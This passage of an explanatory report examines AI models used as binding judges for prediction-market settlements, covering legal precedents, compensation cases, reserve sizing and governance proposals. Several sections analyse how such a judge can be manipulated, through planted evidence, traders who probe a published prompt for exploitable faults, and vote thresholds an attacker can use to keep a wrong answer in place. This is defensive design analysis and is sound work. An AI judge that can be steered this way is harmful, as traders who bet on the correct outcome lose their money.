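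Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords." He thought the answer was obvious, because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". But he would have protected anyone who had bought the bitcoin from B2C2 in good faith. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of that amount on nine exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, though B2C2 did not argue that these sales should prevent the reversal.

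Mance's test is closer to how most people recognise an error, and it would let a court correct one that nobody had foreseen. The majority's approach makes contracts more predictable and leaves the loss with the company that caused the failure and could have written a clearer clause. It also protects only traders who did not plan for the mistake. The owner of a bot programmed to trade only when a price feed has failed, as the bot in the 2019 Synthetix error may have been, would have a weaker case than B2C2.

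The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody programs the model to give a particular answer and it may answer differently on a second run. The trial judge expected the law to develop where a program could be said to have "a mind of its own". A court could instead ask what the person running the model knew before the contract was made, since the majority also counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program.

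The decision also weakens Ana's claim against the winners. The Court of Appeal held that B2C2 was not unjustly enriched, because it had received the bitcoin under valid contracts. If the Norvia contract promised payment based on the model's answer, the Yes holders could make the same argument.

### What Kalshi and Polymarket have paid

Kalshi's best-documented repair began with its contracts on how many games each American football team would win in the 2025 season. The regular season ran until January 4, but Kalshi settled most of the contracts on December 22, according to *The Prediction Market That Couldn't Count Straight* (Edelstein, 2026). Traders complained the same day.

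Kalshi first refunded what the wronged traders had paid for their shares. One had bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10.5 games, and they won 12. Gouker (2026), in *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?*, reports that a moderator on Kalshi's Discord server called the refund "the final result". Gouker's January 6 post about the case drew more than a million views. Within hours, Kalshi decided to pay everyone who had held a correct Yes position the full $1 per share, less the refund.

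A trader who had bought 1,000 shares at 60 cents would have received $600 from the refund and another $400 from the correction. Kalshi presumably left the original payments to the other side in place, in which case it paid the whole $1,000 itself. It has not disclosed the total cost or the number of traders affected. In its email to traders, Kalshi cited no rule and said only that it had decided to pay "upon review". A spokesperson told Edelstein that the company had "quickly resolved" the problem, though more than two weeks had passed.

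Kalshi has a rule for mistaken trades, but it does not cover wrong settlements. *Kalshi Tweaks 'Trader Error' Rules As Prediction Markets Eye Institutional Traders* (O'Boyle, 2025) describes a version that Kalshi proposed in August 2025. A trader would have to request a review within 15 minutes and pay $10,000, which Kalshi would return if its platform had malfunctioned. Kalshi would cancel or adjust only trades at least 20 cents away from fair value. The short deadline limits the harm to people who rely on a trade, but the traders in the Quoine case, who were asleep, would have missed it. The fee would also rule out a claim like that of Risch, who had paid about $160 for his shares in the Khamenei market.

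Polymarket has refunded traders at least once because it disagreed with UMA. In 2024 UMA's voters decided that Barron Trump, Donald Trump's youngest son, had not been involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT. Polymarket thought he had been, and refunded people who had bet on Yes. It does not seem to have published the total it refunded or a rule for such refunds. In the Ukraine minerals market in 2025, a moderator told traders that Polymarket could not refund them because the result was not a "market failure". That is the closest thing to a rule, and it is hard to see why a wrong vote about Barron Trump would be a market failure if a wrong vote about a mineral deal was not.

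Whether a platform pays both sides after a wrong settlement may depend more on the amount at stake than on principle. In a small market, it can afford to do so, and avoiding bad publicity may be worth more than the payment. In a market with tens of millions of dollars at stake, paying both sides could bankrupt it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what repair involves when an automated system makes the same error hundreds of thousands of times. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used a program to look for welfare overpayments. The program averaged each person's income from tax records evenly across fortnights, but the law based benefits on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

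Suppose Mia was unemployed from July to December and then earned A$2,000 a fortnight from January to June. She reported all of this correctly. The program spread her A$26,000 income for the year evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If she could not explain the difference, perhaps because she had lost her old payslips, the government treated her benefits as overpaid and demanded money back.

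The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts. The government continued despite legal advice that income averaging was unlawful and many tribunal decisions rejecting it.

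Compensating the claimants took two settlements. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay the A$751 million and add A$112 million, which The Conversation describes as interest. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two claimants applied to overturn the first settlement because it had not taken into account what officials knew. The government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, which a judge approved in June 2026. With the new evidence, total compensation rose to A$587 million, more than five times the original A$112 million.

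Under the second robodebt settlement, people who had repaid a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750, and those who had not can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them in some other way. Anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment, with limits of A$20,000 for distress and similar harm and A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 onward for assessed ones, by which time some victims will have waited more than ten years. About 116,000 people registered, and those who missed the deadline get nothing from this settlement.

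News reports exaggerate how much money people received. RNZ (2025) put repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion, but that figure seems to include about A$1 billion in debts that the government cancelled before collecting them. The cash comes to about A$1.34 billion. The government is also paying A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the scheme. A company that financed the second case asked for A$71.25 million and receives A$35 million, which comes out of the compensation.

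Money cannot repair all of the harm. The royal commission linked at least three suicides to the Robodebt scheme, according to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*. The new settlement lets people claim for psychiatric illness caused by the death of someone close to them, if a false debt contributed to that death.

The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. His department had advised that the plan needed a change in the law, but the proposal he presented stated that none was necessary, and he did not ask why. The commission also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The claimants accused five senior officials of knowing that the scheme was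 unlawful or not caring whether it was.

None of these people pays anything under the settlement. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) states that the government admits no liability. The judge thought it would have been difficult to prove what individual officials knew, but "smooth sailing" to hold the government liable for their conduct. In 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission was investigating six people referred to it, according to the Mansfield Courier.

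In one way, Robodebt was easier to repair than a wrongly settled market. The government still had the money and records of who had paid it, so it could return every dollar without taking anything from another citizen.

### How large would a reserve have to be?

A platform that cannot recover money from the winners could set aside a reserve in advance. If it settles a total of V dollars, pays a share e of that wrongly, and recovers a share r of the wrong payments before anyone withdraws them, it has to cover V × e × (1 − r) dollars.

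The figures in the table are only illustrative and assume that the platform settles $1 billion and compensates the wronged traders in full. The middle column uses 2.13%, the error rate of Kota's three models when they were unanimous and confident, and the outer columns show the margin of error.

| Share recovered before withdrawal | 1% settled wrongly | 2.13% settled wrongly | 4% settled wrongly |
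|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.0 million | $21.3 million | $40.0 million |
| 25% | $7.5 million | $16.0 million | $30.0 million |
| 50% | $5.0 million | $10.7 million | $20.0 million |
| 75% | $2.5 million | $5.3 million | $10.0 million |
| 90% | $1.0 million | $2.1 million | $4.0 million |

If nothing is recovered, the middle column comes to $2.13 per $100 settled, which traders would probably pay through higher fees. A longer delay could be much cheaper. Holding $1 billion for another week at 5% interest costs about $960,000, but it would save $5.3 million if it raised the share recovered from 50% to 75%.

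These figures are averages, and a reserve must also cover worse-than-average losses. If the $1 billion is spread over 1,000 markets of $1 million each and the errors are independent, the platform will usually settle between 12 and 30 markets wrongly, so $30 million is nearly always enough. If it is spread over ten markets of $100 million each, there is about an 81% chance that the platform settles all of them correctly and a 19% chance that it needs at least $100 million. Real errors would also cluster, because similar models make the same mistakes and attackers prefer large markets.

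Insurance could spread that risk over several platforms. An insurer would need a credible error rate to set its price, but the published tests of AI judges contain no deliberate attacks. The insurer would probably also refuse to cover fraud by a platform's own staff.

A reserve can give traders a reason to cause errors. If it pays the wronged side in full and the wrong winners keep their money, a pair of Yes and No shares that cost about $1 pays $2. A trader who bought 50,000 of each for $50,000 would collect $50,000 from the market and $50,000 from the reserve. The reserve would therefore have to combine each trader's gains and losses on both sides and identify traders who use several wallets. Someone independent should also decide which settlements were wrong, because a platform that owns the reserve saves money each time it rejects a claim.

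## How should an AI judge with binding effect be governed?

Compensating traders after a wrong settlement is expensive, and recovering the money is often impossible. Proposals for governing AI judges therefore focus on the steps before payment, especially who chooses the model, what it may read and who can overrule it.

### Fixing the judge before trading

The best-known proposal comes from Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Hall suggests that whoever creates a contract should record on the blockchain the exact model version and prompt that will be used to judge it, along with the sources the model may consult. Traders can read these terms before deciding whether to take part. When the contract ends, the recorded model runs with the recorded prompt, and its answer decides who gets the money. Nobody can add a clarification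 partway through, as Polymarket did in the Strategy market.

Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes. "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable," he writes, because traders who know a model's habits can allow for them in the price. He wants platforms to start with low-stakes contracts and gradually agree on tested combinations of model and prompt. People would still decide which models to trust and what to do about obviously wrong answers.

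Hall works with a16z's research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain projects. The venture capital firm a16z led a $43 million investment in Gensyn, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises a16z on Gensyn's US$43 Million Series A* (2023), and a16z crypto's *What happens when markets become computers?* mentions its investment in Kalshi. The firm has therefore invested in both Gensyn, which uses AI judges, and Kalshi, which uses staff.

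### Where a fixed judge can still fail

A recorded model may no longer be available when the contract ends. Gensyn's chief executive told The Block that a Delphi model's weights cannot change after the creator has chosen it. That works for an open model, which anyone can download and keep. But Gensyn also offers cloud models such as GPT-5.3 and Claude 4.6, whose developers hold the weights and retire old versions. A market on the 2028 US presidential election could easily still be open when a model chosen in 2026 is retired. The contract would need to name a replacement before trading begins, because choosing one later would bring back the argument about who decides.

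A model may also give a different answer on a second run. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, a reply to Hall, explains that the chips running a model finish calculations in a slightly different order each time, and the small differences can add up to a different result. A losing trader could rerun the recorded prompt and get the opposite answer. The company EigenAI reported identical results in 10,000 test runs after standardising the chips and replacing the usual mathematical software, and Gensyn's repeatable runs serve the same purpose. Repeatable runs can confirm what the model answered, but that answer may still be wrong.

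Recording a web address does not determine what the page will show. Hall describes a contract on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. A contract on the 2025 US government shutdown relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website. The site was not updated until November 13, so traders who had correctly picked November 12 as the end date lost. An AI judge bound to the same map or website would have paid the same people. Hall recommends using several independent sources, but a contract must then specify what happens when they conflict. In the 2024 Venezuelan election, the subject of a market worth more than $6 million, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. A prompt telling the model to follow both official information and credible reporting would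 not have resolved that conflict.

Pricing in a model's faults is harder than Hall suggests. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model misjudges 5% of outcomes in either direction. A Yes share is then worth 86 cents instead of 90, which most traders could accept. But Kota's best combined vote was wrong on 21 of 50 questions about companies, and at that error rate the same share is worth about 56 cents. Hall counts it as a failure when prices mix the chance of an event with guesses about how the judge will rule, and a judge with known faults produces that mixture.

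An average error rate is also a poor guide to how a model will read a particular contract. One of Kota's questions was whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album, meaning the word in the lyrics. One model looked for a performer called Star, and all three wrongly answered No. Kota also examined 486 markets that appeared in the data as more than one question. In 67 of them, the combined vote was right on one question and wrong on another, although the models had the same evidence for both.

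Traders who test a published prompt many times will learn faults that casual traders don't know about. Gensyn warns that a judge is cheap to attack if people can learn its errors in advance. Predictable faults are easier for traders to price in, but they are also easier to exploit.

Hall's proposal also gives the losing side no appeal. He does not explain who would identify an obviously wrong answer or whether the wronged traders would be paid. Evans argues that courts cannot enforce AI awards under current law, and would require more safeguards than Hall if Congress allowed them. In The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law (2026), Evans proposes letting courts examine how the system worked and cancel an award because of a malfunction or systematic bias.

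### How hard should it be to overrule the AI?

Gensyn has calculated how a vote could correct an AI judge without giving control to large token holders. In its design, which Delphi does not appear to use yet, an AI gives the first answer and token holders can overturn it if the share of votes against it reaches a threshold, a. Gensyn assumes that the AI is wrong with probability e, and that an attacker who wants a wrong result controls some of the votes while everyone else votes for the truth.

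The number of votes the attacker needs depends on the AI's answer:

- If the AI is right, which happens with probability 1 − e, the attacker has to overturn its answer and needs a share of at least a.
- If the AI is wrong, which happens with probability e, the attacker only has to stop the honest voters from reaching a. Any share above 1 − a is enough.

Gensyn scores each attack by multiplying the chance of the opportunity by the share of votes the attacker can do without. Overturning a right answer scores (1 − e)(1 − a), and protecting a wrong one scores ea. The system's vulnerability is the larger score:

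vulnerability = max{(1 − e)(1 − a), ea}

Raising the threshold lowers the score for overturning a right answer and raises the score for protecting a wrong one, so the vulnerability is lowest where the two scores are equal. Solving (1 − e)(1 − a) = ea gives a threshold of a = 1 − e and a vulnerability of e(1 − e). For an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 4.75%.

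| Threshold to overturn the AI | Share that can protect a wrong answer | Vulnerability if e = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 50% | 47.5% |
| 65% | Over 35% | 33.25% |
| 80% | Over 20% | 19% |
| 95% | Over 5% | 4.75% |
| 99% | Over 1% | 4.95% |

This result requires the AI to be neutral, meaning its answer does not depend on who has bet on what. UMA's proposers can see the market and may hold shares in it. If bettors can influence the first answer, the designer has to plan for any error rate between 0 and 1. The vulnerability is then the larger of a and 1 − a, which is never below 50%. Gensyn concludes that a 50% threshold is the best option for a system like UMA. It treats UMA's rule as a simple majority, although UMA's own documentation requires 65% of staked tokens.

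### What a 95% threshold costs

If overturning an AI judge's answer takes 95% of the votes, anyone with more than 5% can keep a wrong answer in place. In the Ukraine minerals market, one holder cast an estimated 25% of the votes. That holder could not have come close to overturning a correct No from a neutral AI, but could have kept a wrong Yes in place without help. Gensyn reports that nine wallets control nearly half of UMA's voting power in Polymarket disputes, so at least one of them probably has more than 5%.

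The 4.75% is a score for comparing thresholds, not the probability of a theft. It also depends on several assumptions:

- **The other voters know the truth and vote for it.** In a case like Zelensky's suit, honest voters disagree. If 6% of them sincerely side with the AI, its answer stands, so a 95% threshold in effect makes the AI the final judge of every ambiguous contract.
- **The platform knows the error rate.** Kota's best combined vote was wrong 16.57% of the time. For that rate, the best threshold is about 83% and the vulnerability is 13.8%.
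- **Nobody tampers with the evidence.** Gensyn leaves this problem to a later article. If planted evidence raised the AI's chance of error in one market to 50% while the threshold stayed at 95%, the vulnerability there would be 47.5%, about the same as without a neutral AI. If the evidence were certain to fool the AI, it would be 95%.
- **Any wrong answer suits the attacker.** In a market with 11 possible outcomes, an attacker who must pick one wrong outcome beforehand has a smaller chance that the AI will make that exact mistake. If the errors spread evenly, the vulnerability falls to about 0.5%. A Yes-or-No market has only one wrong answer, so it gets no such benefit.

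Gensyn also suggests adjusting the threshold to the AI's confidence in each answer. Kota's results suggest the best threshold would be roughly 98% when the three models agreed confidently, 75% when they agreed less confidently and 58% when they split. Voters could then correct a doubtful answer unless an attacker held over 42% of the votes. This works only if the AI's confidence matches its real error rate. When Kota's models split, the more confident answers were right 56.5% of the time and the less confident ones 58.2%, so disagreement was a more useful warning than low confidence.

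### What other safeguards would have changed

The table sets seven other measures against actual cases. A safeguard that fits a case might still not have changed the result.

| Safeguard | Case it fits | Case it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides when models disagree | The 211 questions on which Kota's models split | Glen Powell, where all three models were wrong |
| No votes from people with a position | The Trump–Xi question, where two voters held shares | Zelensky's suit, where careful readers could disagree |
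| Written reasons | Ukraine minerals, where voters had no agreement to cite | Strategy's bitcoin, where Polymarket did give a reason |
| Published error rates | Questions about companies | The Paris temperature sensor |
| An appeal outside the platform | Kalshi's football contracts | Khamenei, if the death clause was valid |
| Liability for whoever chooses the judge | Kalshi's football contracts | Cardi B, if Kalshi followed its terms |
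| Wording checks before launch | The "Warner Bros." market | Kalshi's football contracts, which had clear terms |

**Escalating** cases when the models disagreed would have caught fewer than half of the errors in Kota's test. A simple majority of the models was wrong on 203 questions, and all three agreed on 114 of them. Gensyn suggests letting anyone pay to move a case from a cheap model to a stronger one, with a token vote as the last resort. A stronger model would also have to search again to correct an error like the one about Glen Powell.

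Escalating markets to a human based on the amount of money at stake may work better. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found that the top 1% of 802,863 Polymarket markets, about 8,000 over more than three years, had 62.4% of the trading volume. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes a question. At that rate, one person could check all 8,000 in about 1,740 hours, roughly a year's work. Large markets probably take longer, but a platform handling billions of dollars could afford even ten times that effort. Small markets, like many of those on Delphi, would still depend on the AI.

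**Barring interested voters** addresses a real conflict of interest, though how much that conflict matters is disputed. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's blog series on prediction markets, points out that UMA's token gains value when people trust the oracle, which gives every holder a reason to vote honestly. At Shepstone's valuation of $44 million for all the tokens, someone with 5% holds $2.2 million and would lose $220,000 if a scandal cut the price by 10%. A large bet could win more than that. The ban is also hard to enforce because a voter can trade from another wallet.

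Although an AI judge has no position in the market it settles, the creator of a Delphi market does, and Gensyn says creators often profit from it. If people with a stake in the outcome were barred from deciding it, someone other than the creator would have to run the model. Gensyn already lets some partners hand this task to outside companies, and that could become the rule for every market.

An AI judge could easily give **written reasons**, and Gensyn already displays the model's reply beside the prompt. Like a lender's reasons for refusing a loan, they help only if they are specific and the reader can act on them. In the minerals market, a voter required to name the signed agreement could not have done so.

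**Error rates** would be most useful if platforms measured them against careful human checks and published them by subject. Delphi's creator statistics instead include a "settlement percentage", the share of a creator's markets settled on time. Gensyn's guide treats 100% as a sign of a reputable creator, though a creator who settled every market on time but wrongly would also score 100%.

**An outside appeal** would matter most when a platform defends its own mistake, as Kalshi at first did over its football contracts. An independent adjudicator could have checked the league table in minutes. In the Strategy market, an outsider who read the original rule would probably have chosen Yes. The platform has to hold the pot until the appeal deadline passes, because otherwise correcting a payout would take new money.

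**Liability** would give whoever bears it a financial reason to adopt the other measures. On Delphi, the market's creator chooses the judge from Gensyn's list of models and usually uses Gensyn's template. Because a creator may be anonymous or have little money, it makes more sense for the platform to pay the wronged trader and then recover the money from a careless creator. The tribunal in the Air Canada case used similar reasoning when it held the airline responsible for its chatbot. The platform would still have to stop traders from claiming on both sides of a market, as it would with a reserve.

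### Does checking the wording help?

Kalshi uses an AI agent called Harrison, built on Anthropic's Claude, to test draft contracts. The Paypers reports that Harrison flags weak wording and recommends either changes or one of more than 500 templates. One employee fills in the template and another reviews it. The contract then waits one to two hours before it goes live, and Kalshi offers a bounty to users who find flaws.

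Kalshi has had disputes that such a check might prevent. It listed a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros." on an earnings call in January 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts*, the executive said "Warner Brothers" and Kalshi settled the market as No. If a reviewer had asked beforehand whether the full pronunciation counted, one sentence could have resolved the question.

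Evidence is mixed on how well a contract's wording can predict disputes. The best language model that Wen and colleagues tested could barely predict them from a contract's rules. Mahrous did better on 529,408 Polymarket markets with a statistical model that used the subject and the type of source as well as the wording. Given one disputed and one undisputed market, the model ranked the disputed one as riskier 78% of the time.

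Ranking markets is still far from predicting individual disputes, because only 0.31% of the markets had one. Reviewing the riskiest 5% would mean reading about 26,500 contracts to find roughly 450 that led to disputes, or one in 59, and would miss nearly three-quarters of the disputed markets. That would be a poor use of a human team's time, but Harrison can read every draft, and a false alarm takes an employee only a few minutes.

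Mahrous also found that each extra school grade of reading difficulty went with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Contracts with no identifiable source had about five times the odds of those that used an automatic data feed. Contracts with a clause for unusual cases had 3.8 times the odds of those without, probably because drafters add such clauses when they expect trouble. Among contracts with such a clause, fuller coverage went with fewer disputes. These are correlations, so simplifying a contract might not lower its risk by the same amount. Many disputes also concern answers that someone proposed too early, and better wording would prevent few of those.

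### When a human reviewer corrects errors

Several of these safeguards rely on a person to check the AI. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the system and the company behind it.

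*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to an employee who approves 300 AI proposals a day. An eight-hour day allows 96 seconds for each proposal, whereas Bosse and colleagues' expert could have checked about 37 questions in a day that long. The book argues that approving proposals this fast is evidence that the oversight has failed, and that the company remains legally accountable. It notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the company behind an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's work.

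Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how the choices available to a reviewer affect their sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people watched ten videos of a simulated delivery drone. In each emergency, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen showed six actions, but for some groups an AI had disabled all but four, two or one. In the final round, every action led to a crash.

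People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Only the single-option group chose better than the others, because the AI had left them only the correct action in the first nine rounds. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in under 2% of decisions.

A settlement screen that shows the AI's answer above an "Approve" button is close to the single-option condition. Reviewers can refuse, but few are likely to unless they see another answer. The experiment is limited as evidence about settlement because the participants were not experts, nothing real was at stake, and Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt. The AI's recommendations were also right until the last round, so the results do not show how often a reviewer would catch a wrong one.

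Reviewers are more likely to find errors if they work out the answer for themselves. Bosse and colleagues' expert did this and found four errors in 100 questions. Similarly, at Kalshi, one employee enters an outcome, a second determines it independently, and Harrison checks whether both match its own suggestion. Harder cases, such as a Supreme Court ruling, go through another review that can include the chief regulatory officer. Independent reviewers can still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same false source, as they would have with the Paris sensor.

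A platform could test whether its reviewers catch the AI's errors by mixing answers it knows to be wrong into the ones they review. Suppose the AI errs 5% of the time and the reviewers never overturn a right answer. If they catch 40 of 50 planted errors, about 1% of markets would still pay the wrong side. If they catch only five, the figure would be 4.5%, and the review would mainly make an employee nominally responsible for the AI's mistakes.
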